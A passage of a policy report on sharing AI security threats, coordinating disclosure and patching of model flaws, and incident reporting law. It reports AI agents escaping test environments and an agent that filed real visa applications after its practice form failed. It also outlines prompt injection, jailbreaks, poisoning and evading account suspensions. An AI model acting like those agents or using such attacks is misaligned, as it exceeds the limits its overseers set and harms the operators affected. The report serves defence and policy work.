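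The ten-member example suggests one reason. If the law lapses but anonymity and reciprocity remain, the cost of a report rises to 1.5 units, and reporting is still worthwhile for a member as long as three others report. Members of an established centre, each with nine others reporting, would therefore continue, but a new centre would find it harder to start. Companies may also have expected Congress to renew the Act retroactively, as it did. Neither explanation is very reassuring about a permanent expiry, particularly for an AI centre, which would be new.

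Wiley Rein credits the Act with helping the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the intruders, and information went to 80 other countries where the group had also targeted networks. This is good evidence that sharing helps, but it doesn't show that the companies wouldn't have shared information without the Act.

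Even with the Act in force, developers should be careful about what they decide together. Telling a rival that a group of accounts looks like a distillation campaign is sharing security information, but agreeing that nobody will serve a particular customer starts to look like a boycott. That customer may be a start-up that competes with them all. It is safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself whether to serve the customer.

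### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Companies and officials also need somewhere to plan together, which an ISAC doesn't fully provide. For nearly two decades they had the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, or CIPAC, whose private meetings were exempt from the federal law on open advisory committees. The Homeland Security Department ended it in March 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in July 2026, so for 16 months officials lacked the usual legal arrangement for seeking an industry's joint advice in private.

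The new framework could suit shared models better than the old one. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said in February that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wanted the replacement to allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and to give a voice to companies that previously had no clear place. A group on model security could bring together a developer, a cloud company, a software vendor and a hospital, which belong to different sectors and might otherwise never meet.

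ANCHOR-CI's closed meetings make frank discussion easier, but they don't provide the 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits. They also make it hard for outsiders to see whether large developers are using the councils to lobby. Publishing the members' names and the subject of each meeting would reveal little to an attacker.

### The AI-ISAC that has not opened

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director and what was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a specific sector. That made sense for a technology that every sector uses, but it was unclear who would join.

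Six months later the plan was in draft. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), Andersen described a "pre-decisional memo" containing several options that was still moving between departments. He gave no launch date. The government was trying to balance official and industry leadership and to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel it had to build a parallel group later.

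No AI-focused ISAC was known to have launched by early December 2026. In July, Gekker and colleagues were still recommending one, or something equivalent, to close the gap.

Political attention has meanwhile moved to the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that the president had assigned it to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators and AI companies. A month later, experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* thought the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators because it had left out CISA.

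CNA reported that on 12 November the Force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and ways for infrastructure companies to come forward without fear of legal consequences. These are the right problems to address, but sharing standards also need a body to receive the reports, and the public account doesn't name the AI-ISAC or any other body for that role.

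One federal channel is CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses. CISA's playbook for the collaborative sets out what protections apply and what the agency will do with a report. The channel's usefulness depends on whether the short-staffed agency has enough people to read the reports.

### A new centre or an existing one

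IT-ISAC argues that the government doesn't need an AI-ISAC. It points out that attackers use many tools and that nobody has created a separate centre for phishing. The government can send intelligence about AI threats to the existing centres through established procedures. Those centres exchange material through a National Council of ISACs, and each one can adapt a warning to its own industry. IT-ISAC isn't neutral, since it would lose influence to a new body, but its argument about reach is a good one, because a water company is far more likely to read an alert from the centre it already belongs to.

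The argument is weaker for attacks on the models themselves. IT-ISAC mostly discusses attackers' use of AI. Gekker and colleagues are concerned with theft, poisoning and model flaws. They argue that existing channels aren't designed to collect such cases consistently, remove the sensitive details and pass them between competing developers and their customers. Analysts who understand both machine learning and security are needed for this work, but they are scarce, so a dozen sector centres would struggle to hire a team each.

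A developers' group inside an existing centre would address most of the points in both arguments. It would have its own analysts and confidentiality rules, and the health, finance and water centres would rewrite its alerts for their own members. IT-ISAC is the obvious candidate to host it. This would be quicker than founding a new organisation, and the government could still create one if the host failed to recruit the analysts within, say, a year. The main risk is that the host would neglect the group because it has other priorities.

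Someone has to decide who can join the information-sharing arrangement. Gekker and colleagues leave membership criteria, access tiers and fees for further work, but they want enforceable rules on how members handle and use shared information, and suggest tying some membership benefits to reporting. One workable arrangement would give developers and cloud companies the details of attempted thefts, give software vendors and large operators the technical signs of an attack, and send everyone else free alerts in plain language. Companies that host open-weight models for download should get at least the technical signs, because a poisoned file may pass through their servers before anyone else sees it.

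Deciding what to share with foreign developers is harder. Hospitals may rely on an open-weight model from a Chinese company that American developers suspect of copying their models. The centre would be unwise to share its reports on theft with that company. It could still tell the company about flaws in the hospitals' model, since fixing them would benefit the hospitals.

### The Frontier Model Forum and distillation

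The leading developers already have their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses specific to their models. Gekker and colleagues credit it with some coordination among part of the industry, but find gaps in its participation, its depth on security and its day-to-day operational sharing. Andersen hoped to make a separate industry group unnecessary, and the Forum is arguably such a group.

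Distillation is a natural subject for such a group because a copier working on the industrial scale described in NSTM-4, the White House's April 2026 memorandum, can spread its queries across many accounts and several developers. Suppose it opens 2,000 accounts, split evenly among four companies. Each company sees 500 customers asking about mathematics, which may not look unusual. The companies would have to compare records to see that all 2,000 accounts ask questions from the same long list and pay from the same few sources.

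Developers could compare their suspicious accounts without exchanging customer lists. Each would send the Forum's staff scrambled payment details from those accounts, and the staff would report only the matches. Each developer would then investigate its own customers. A university testing several models with the same questions would also produce matches, so developers should not close an account because of a match alone, and customers need a way to appeal.

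The Forum's exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge how much its members share about distillation or how quickly. The operators who depend on the models aren't members. They may have little use for news of distillation, but they need to hear about a poisoned component. The Forum should therefore have a written agreement with an ISAC about which warnings it will pass on and how soon.

### Classified warnings

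An ISAC works mostly with unclassified information, but the government's best knowledge of foreign hackers is secret. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where intelligence officers and developers' staff would work together on classified material. Hersman, a former defence official now at the research organisation GovAI, is mainly concerned with people who might use AI to develop biological and other weapons. Her design would also suit efforts to stop foreign states from stealing models, and she includes evidence of foreign targeting in the information companies should contribute.

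Companies would send the centre patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do. They would keep identifiable user records and proprietary information to themselves. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats. Government and industry would govern the centre jointly. It would have no role in spying or law enforcement, and officials could not use what it received to punish the company that sent it.

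Companies will find that last promise the hardest to believe. Hersman wrote shortly after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks in June 2026, and she thinks trust between companies and the government is running low. A firewall set in law would help more than one in the centre's charter, which a later administration could rewrite.

Secrecy also limits how many people the centre can help. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and to include only US citizens. She proposes sharing "tear line" versions of reports, which leave out the secret parts. For example, a full intelligence report might explain how an agency learned that a foreign service had targeted a cloud company's contractors. The tear-line version would only advise developers to check contractors' logins from the past month. Any security team could act on that advice without knowing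 the source.

The law can discourage sharing here too. Hersman warns that sending certain weapons-related findings, even to the government, might break export control rules and expose a developer to criminal liability. She thinks Congress may need to create an exemption like the one in the 2015 Act. On antitrust, she cites a 2014 policy statement from the two US competition authorities as a precedent, and suggests that the centre combine the companies' anonymised data so that the companies don't hand it to each other.

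A fusion centre would be useful alongside an ISAC but should not replace it, because it could warn forty people with security clearances about a foreign campaign within hours while thousands of operators using the same model waited for an unclassified version. Its managers should therefore have a deadline for producing an unclassified version of any urgent warning.

### When sharing is failing

A good measure of the centre's success is how many different members sent something useful in the past quarter, and what share of it came from the top three. The number of reports is a poor measure, because one member can send thousands of network addresses automatically. If the top three's share keeps rising, the centre is close to depending on a few companies' goodwill.

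Delay can be measured as the time between a member's first report and the point when others can act on it. AI developers' record on prompt disclosure isn't encouraging. CNA reports that in 2026 OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, often weeks or months later and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A centre has the same problem if its members regularly learn of attacks from the news. Compulsory reporting can shorten the delay, but it tends to make companies consult their lawyers first, so it is still worth having a voluntary channel for warnings that companies don't yet fully understand.

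Small operators are easy to lose because they rarely complain. MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for American state and local governments, began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in 2025. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments say they have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Even a free alert is useless to them if it is a file of network addresses that nobody on staff knows how to load.

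A centre can test whether recipients act on its alerts by sending a harmless practice alert that asks each one to check for a named file and reply. After 24 hours, its analysts compare the replies from large banks with those from rural clinics. If most of the banks have answered and most of the clinics haven't, the centre should also send the next alert to the clinics' software vendors.

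## Getting a fix to everyone who uses a flawed model

When the model itself is flawed, operators need a fix as well as a warning. Software companies usually handle fixes through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and keeps the details secret until a fix is ready. Security specialists call this period of secrecy an embargo.

### From a private report to a public notice

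Suppose a researcher finds that text hidden in a document can make a hosted model ignore the limits that a hospital's software vendor set. A disclosure process designed for models would have six steps.

1. The researcher sends the developer the model's version, the product through which they reached it, and enough detail to repeat the test.
2. The developer repeats the test, confirms the flaw and estimates how much harm it could do.
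3. The developer or a neutral coordinator finds out which other models have the flaw, and tells their developers and the cloud companies that host them in confidence.
4. The developers prepare a remedy and try it out with the researcher and a few operators.
5. Operators get a warning that explains what to install or switch off, but not how to carry out the attack.
6. Once most operators have acted, the developer publishes the details and credits the researcher.

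A coordinator is most useful at the third step, because a developer has little reason to contact its rivals. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played this role for ordinary software for decades.

Governments can also find flaws. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US and British testing institutes found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies then described improvements they had made as a result. But the institutes already had agreements with both companies, so we can't infer much from their experience about how an unknown researcher would fare.

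An embargo also needs a deadline, or a developer could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely while the finder stays silent. Google's researchers generally give software companies 90 days. That seems reasonable for a model flaw that requires retraining, but if a filter can block the attack, the developer should need only days.

### Why models are harder to repair than programs

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by tracing it to a few lines of code and replacing them, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights. The same attack may also work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a developer may wrongly reject a report of it. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of never seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

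The same problem affects tests of a fix. A developer needs about 300 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 1%. Even a large improvement may not stop a persistent attacker. If a fix cuts the success rate from 3% to 0.3%, someone who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An official who hears that a developer has fixed a flaw should therefore ask how many times the developer tested the fix and how often the attack still works.

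| Remedy | How soon it could be ready | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model new standing instructions | Hours | The model may not follow them reliably |
| Filter suspicious requests or answers | Hours to days | Attackers reword the request, and the filter blocks some innocent ones |
| Take away a permission, such as sending email | Hours to days | The service loses a feature |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Unrelated behaviour may change |

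Taking away a permission is often the best emergency measure, because it limits the damage even when the attack still works. The vendor or hospital can usually do this without waiting for the developer.

A fix can also break an operator's service. Suppose 300 hospitals each send a model 2,000 patient messages a day, and a new filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 3,000 messages a day in total. The developer can reduce this risk by letting operators test the new version and releasing it to a small share of traffic first. It may also need to keep the old version running for operators that aren't ready to switch, but only until a fixed date, because the old version still has the flaw.

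It is also harder to work out who else is affected. Two software products usually share a flaw because they share code, which their makers can look up. The attack contests described earlier suggest that models from rival developers can share a weakness without sharing any files, so somebody has to test each model.

### Where finders can report a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One developer's form had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three channels let the finder stay anonymous. The study found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models must therefore fill in five forms, and if they stop after the first, the other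 four companies may not learn of it.

Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this work. It has six required fields, and finders can send it to as many developers, coordinators and databases as they choose. It also collects details that developers need and most forms omit, such as whether the finder used the model through its own website or inside another product. The system doesn't store reports centrally, so it doesn't create a collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

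The form looks useful, but the evidence so far comes from trial sessions with researchers, and nobody has shown that it gets flaws fixed sooner. Five companies that receive the same report may also still disagree on a publication date. If one publishes early, the other four companies' customers are exposed, so a coordinator would still have to manage the case.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% offered no public way to report a security flaw and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel, so the companies without one are mostly other firms in the supply chain. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital's AI assistant may have nobody to tell if the vendor has no channel and won't say whose model it uses.

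Companies that have a channel for reporting flaws may still reject some types of report. Among the policies that addressed each type of flaw, 6 of 7 accepted reports of data poisoning and 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection, but only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks, which are requests that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Google explained that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible, and Meta excluded some problems because it couldn't reproduce them consistently. A company can reasonably refuse to pay for reports of every odd answer its model gives, but it should still read them, because a jailbreak that works on many models may be a flaw that other developers need to hear about.

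### Legal protection for finders

Testing a model can look much like attacking it, so developers sometimes suspend researchers' accounts. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, says in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that some researchers then open new accounts or route their traffic through other servers to continue, which may expose them to legal claims. A study summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

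US law only partly protects researchers who test AI models for flaws. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office concluded that several common ways of testing AI don't violate the ban on bypassing digital locks. But it refused to create an exemption, so other methods may still be legally risky, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

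Companies can fill some of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version for AI research in January. A company that adopts it also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over research the company authorised. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others, probably because the companies that had thought about AI flaws were also more careful in general.

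The developers that most dislike scrutiny are the least likely to promise voluntarily to protect people who find flaws. A government could require this promise from every developer of a designated model. The promise should protect finders who take no customer data, stop once they have proved the flaw and report it privately. It should still protect them if the developer ignores the report and they publish after the deadline.

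### Numbering flaws in models

Software security relies on a shared numbering system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE runs with CISA's support. Because each known flaw has its own number, a hospital can match a government alert against the products on its computers, even if companies describe the flaw differently.

The CVE system's AI-related entries mostly cover the software around models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% were relevant to AI, and two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software used to build or run AI systems. The other third, roughly 670 entries or 0.52% of the total, involved attacks aimed at the AI itself. An automated classifier will make some mistakes, but only very large errors would change the overall picture.

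One reason is that companies exclude model behaviour. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers, and it handles jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour through separate channels. If a developer quietly fixes a hosted model, the hospital has nothing to install, so a number may seem pointless. But the hospital might want to check its records for signs that someone used the flaw before the fix, and it can't if it never learns of the flaw.

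NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* raises a more principled objection, that a CVE number should identify a specific weakness someone can fix, whereas most attacks on models exploit how all models work. Numbering each attack would create noise, so NVIDIA would assign numbers to the surrounding applications instead. It would make an exception for weights that contain a repeatable backdoor caused by deliberately poisoned training data.

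NVIDIA is right that nobody needs a CVE number for the general fact that people can trick models. Its argument is weaker when version 4.1 of a model has a flaw that the developer has fixed in version 4.2. Operators then need to know which version they have, and a CVE number would help as it does for software. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, a CVE working group began deciding in August 2024 which AI weaknesses should qualify. If the group excludes most model flaws, a separate register could list the affected versions, the models adapted from them, the measured success rate of attacks and the available remedies.

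A newer CVE Program project, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, is a six-month trial for leading AI companies that find large numbers of bugs in other people's software. It doesn't cover flaws in the companies' own models. The companies must have a person validate each finding, check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix. If the supplier can't issue CVE numbers itself, the AI company may publish an entry after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. Seventy-two hours would be far too short to retrain a model, but the requirement to propose a fix where feasible would be worth copying.

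### Gold Eagle

The June executive order gave the US Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it had already begun taking in reports. The White House promised that it would reduce duplicate scanning and make repairs faster and better prioritised. Gold Eagle covers vulnerabilities in software and networks, including the many that AI now finds, but makes no provision for flaws in AI models.

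The clearinghouse is a response to a sudden rise in known bugs. Testing with Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly uncovered 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. Developers of open-source AI models also take part, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), but officials didn't name them.

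In August, CISA described how Gold Eagle works, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The system takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the disclosure rules become cases in VINCE, an existing online platform where finders, coordinators and affected companies work on a fix. Anyone can report to VINCE, anonymously if they prefer, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

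Gold Eagle, the Trump administration's clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is in the Treasury. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at launch the administration hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

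Experts quoted by TechTarget were cautiously optimistic. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf called Gold Eagle a step in the right direction, but worried that it would send technical staff too many unprocessed alerts and that foreign hackers would target its database. Joshua Copeland of Crescendo, which makes customer-service AI, wanted minimum standards of evidence, independent checks and priority for flaws that attackers already use. A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

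The worry about volume has good support. Some participants at a July forum had seen reports increase tenfold or more (CVE Program, 2026). According to the summary of their comments, the main bottleneck was checking and sorting reports. Repairs were also falling behind discoveries. A clearinghouse that removes duplicates would therefore save work, but confirming bugs faster won't help a company that has nobody free to fix them.

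### What a clearinghouse for model flaws could reuse

Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists Gold Eagle's planned functions, which range from coordinating scans to distributing patches. Not all of these functions would suit AI models equally well.

| Function | Use for model flaws |
|---|---|
| Taking in reports | Reusable if the form also asks for the model's version and how often the attack works |
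| Removing duplicates | Harder, because two very different requests may exploit the same weakness |
| Coordinating scans | Useful for stopping several teams from testing one model while nobody tests another |
| Confirming the flaw | Needs new staff, repeated trials and access to the models |
| Setting priorities | Reusable with a map of which critical services depend on each model |
| Managing a case among several companies | Reusable almost unchanged through VINCE |
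| Distributing fixes | Unnecessary for a model that its developer hosts, but valuable for cloud hosts and open weights |

The government could extend Gold Eagle and VINCE to accept reports of model flaws fairly cheaply. CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026) is the natural body to confirm the reports because it has testing agreements with developers, but it would need a larger budget. The model-flaw team should have its own queue, or a few hundred subtle reports about models could wait behind thousands of ordinary bug reports.

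The clearinghouse shouldn't promise that models will be repaired as quickly as software. At the forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written software fixes he discussed needed no changes from a person. But those fixes rewrite lines of code, and a model's weights have no equivalent lines to rewrite.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. In an invented example, 10,000 deployments use a flawed model, and half of those still using it update each month. After *t* months, the number still exposed is

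10,000 × (½)^*t*.

After six months, that leaves about 156. A developer that hosted the same model for 10,000 customers might correct it for all of them in a day.

| Situation | Exposed after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, corrected centrally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open weights, half of the remainder update each month | 5,000 | 1,250 | 156 |
| Open weights, a fifth of the remainder update each month | 8,000 | 5,120 | 2,621 |
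| Open weights, half update each month but 500 never do | 5,250 | 1,688 | 648 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because some operators forget that they have a copy or lose the employee who installed it. By the sixth month, those 500 make up more than three quarters of the exposed deployments. Further general reminders would do little for them, so someone has to find them individually.

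According to the table, if the developer publishes details of the attack after one month, between half and four fifths of open-weight deployments will still be vulnerable to it. Waiting three months would reduce that to between an eighth and a half, depending on how quickly operators update. Waiting also carries some risk, because an attacker can work out what the developer changed by comparing how the old and new versions behave.

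People also make new models from open-weight ones, for example by adapting them to medical records or compressing them to run on cheaper machines. These new models may keep the original flaw, and correcting the original doesn't correct them. Whoever made each one has to adapt or compress the corrected model again, and they may no longer be maintaining theirs.

Some users, such as those who want help with a crime, won't want the fix. They can keep the old version, and anyone with the weights can switch off a separate filter or retrain the model on a fairly small number of examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Updates to open weights can therefore protect operators who want them, such as a bank whose model obeys instructions hidden in emails, but they can't protect the public from people who want to misuse the model.

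Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have released most of the strongest open-weight models since early 2025. US companies that offer them include Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection, according to Claims Journal. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate concerns general capability and is now a year old, but even models a year behind would be good enough for many hospitals and banks. The developer responsible for correcting a flaw will often be in China, where American and European agencies can request a fix but not order one.

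### Where someone can still act

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, a website that stores models for download | Label or block the flawed version, offer the new one first and message known users | Remove copies from users' machines |
| Cloud host | Replace the model for all customers who use its managed version | Change copies that customers installed themselves |
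| Developer | Sign the corrected files and list the affected versions | Make anyone install them |
| Operator | Update, add a filter or take away permissions | Fix a model hidden inside a vendor's product |

Cloud hosts are the most powerful of these because they restore some of the central control that open weights lack. If 7,000 of the 10,000 deployments in the example used managed services from three large hosts, those three companies could correct all 7,000 in a few days. A government should know which hosts offer each designated model and have a contact at each one who can act at night.

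Repositories can reach the widest range of people, including those who adapt models. Many models' pages name the model they were adapted from, so a repository can follow those links and warn the makers of the descendants. The links are incomplete because users enter many of them by hand. Blocking a flawed version can disrupt systems that download it every time they start, so the repository should give operators notice first unless the file is actively dangerous. Repositories are also attractive targets, because hackers who controlled one could replace the corrected model with a poisoned one. Hugging Face, the largest repository, suffered a breach in July 2026.

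Signing the files reduces that danger. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key. The operator's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key, so it can detect a change to even one weight. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025. A valid signature proves where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data that created a backdoor, the signature would still be valid.

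Operators also need a record of each model they use, with its version, fingerprint, source and the original model it was adapted from. A hospital with such a record can find out in minutes whether a warning applies to it, instead of having to ask every vendor. Public purchasing rules could require vendors to supply the record and pass on warnings within, say, two days.

Even an operator that knows its model is flawed may be slow to act. Gekker and colleagues note that problems with distribution, integration, staffing and cost can delay a fix that already exists. For critical operators, the lead agency could lend engineers or pay for testing. It should also track the share of operators still exposed after 30 and 180 days. If that share is hardly falling, operators may not have received the warning, or the fix may have broken their service when they tried it. The agency should call a few of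 them to ask.

### Who should get early warning

Each additional organisation that knows about an unfixed flaw might leak it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, telling five creates about a 5% chance of a leak, and telling 100 creates about a 63% chance. Before publication, the coordinator should therefore warn only the organisations that can do something useful with the information, and tell each one only what it needs to know.

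The coordinator can first ask rival developers to run a test on their own models, then give the full report only to those whose models fail. The coordinator should be neutral, because a developer might delay telling a competitor about a flaw or use the flaw in its own advertising. All affected companies should publish on the same day unless the flaw leaks or attackers begin to use it.

Small cloud hosts as well as large ones need the corrected files before the public notice. In mid-2017, for example, Google researchers told chip makers about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in their processors, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. The largest cloud companies had months to prepare, but many smaller ones learned of the flaws from the news. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it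 told the US government.

Foreign hosts are the hardest case. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within two days. It isn't clear that a model flaw would count, but a coordinator has to allow that Chinese intelligence might learn of any flaw disclosed to a Chinese host. Leaving Chinese hosts out would expose their customers, who may include hospitals in other countries. It would also be impractical when the flawed model is Chinese, because its developer has to fix it.

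A reasonable compromise is to give foreign and domestic hosts the corrected files and an installation date at the same time, but withhold the explanation of the attack from any host that the law might force to hand it over. The same caution applies to the United States. A Chinese developer might hesitate to report a flaw to Gold Eagle because the Pentagon helps run it.

Critical operators should usually get advice, such as "turn off this feature until Thursday", a few days before a flaw is made public. They rarely need to know how the attack works. The national response teams of countries that depend on the model should get the same advice on the same day, or hospitals in those countries will be the last to act.

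Some embargoes will fail. News of Meltdown and Spectre came out on 3 January 2018, six days early, and some companies had to rush out their fixes. The coordinator should write a short public warning on the first day of each case and update it as the remedy develops, so that it always has something useful to send if the news leaks.

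## Reporting incidents and responding to them

A model can do harm before anyone has a fix, and sometimes before anyone knows it has a flaw. Whoever notices a problem has to decide whom to tell and how soon. Legal requirements for reporting are uneven, partly because rules define "incident" differently.

### Incidents, control incidents and near misses

Most security rules deal with cybersecurity incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) adds two terms for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as visiting websites or running code.

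| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident | Something endangers a computer system or its information without authority | An intruder copies a developer's model weights |
| Control incident | An agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, against the limits set by whoever runs it | An agent in a test breaks into a real company |
| Control near miss | No control incident happens, but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable | Staff find that an agent's test machine had an open internet connection, which the agent didn't use |

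A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. One event can be both, but it needn't be. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

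The agencies leave out actions that an attacker caused, through prompt injection or a backdoor, because somebody instructed the agent to take them. This distinction helps investigators find the cause, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to report. A hospital whose AI assistant has deleted a week of appointments won't know on the first day whether an attacker was involved. The reporting form should accept both kinds of event, which can be sorted later.

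*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much wider definition of an incident. A developer would write down the claims that support its case for releasing a model, and any event that weakens one of them would be an incident. If the developer claims that its agents can't reach the internet, one harmless visit to a weather site would count. This would catch problems early, but it would also reward developers for claiming as little as possible, so a regulator would need to require a minimum set of claims.

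### How a law about attacks can miss the developer

The main US reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It will cover most companies in the 16 critical sectors, apart from many small businesses. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, a company must report a substantial incident that it experiences itself.

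Suppose an AI agent breaks into a software vendor while a developer is testing it. The vendor has had an incident but may not know that an AI agent caused it. The developer has the records that explain the attack, but its lawyers could argue that nobody attacked the developer. If the vendor is small enough to be exempt, perhaps no one has to report anything. The Act fits even less well when a model gives a clinic dangerous advice, because nobody has broken into anything.

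CIRCIA's duties are also not yet in force. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* reports that CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House budget office on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on 10 November. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

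| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | A substantial cyber incident at the company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident happened; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | A subpoena, which a court can enforce |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
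| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State agencies | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

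The EU code sets the most useful deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which is fair because the victim often notices first. The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

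The state laws set short reporting deadlines but cover few kinds of incident. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign state stole a developer's best model, the developer might not have to report it to California. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case so far of an agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met the states' definition, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases.

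### The practices of 16 October 2026

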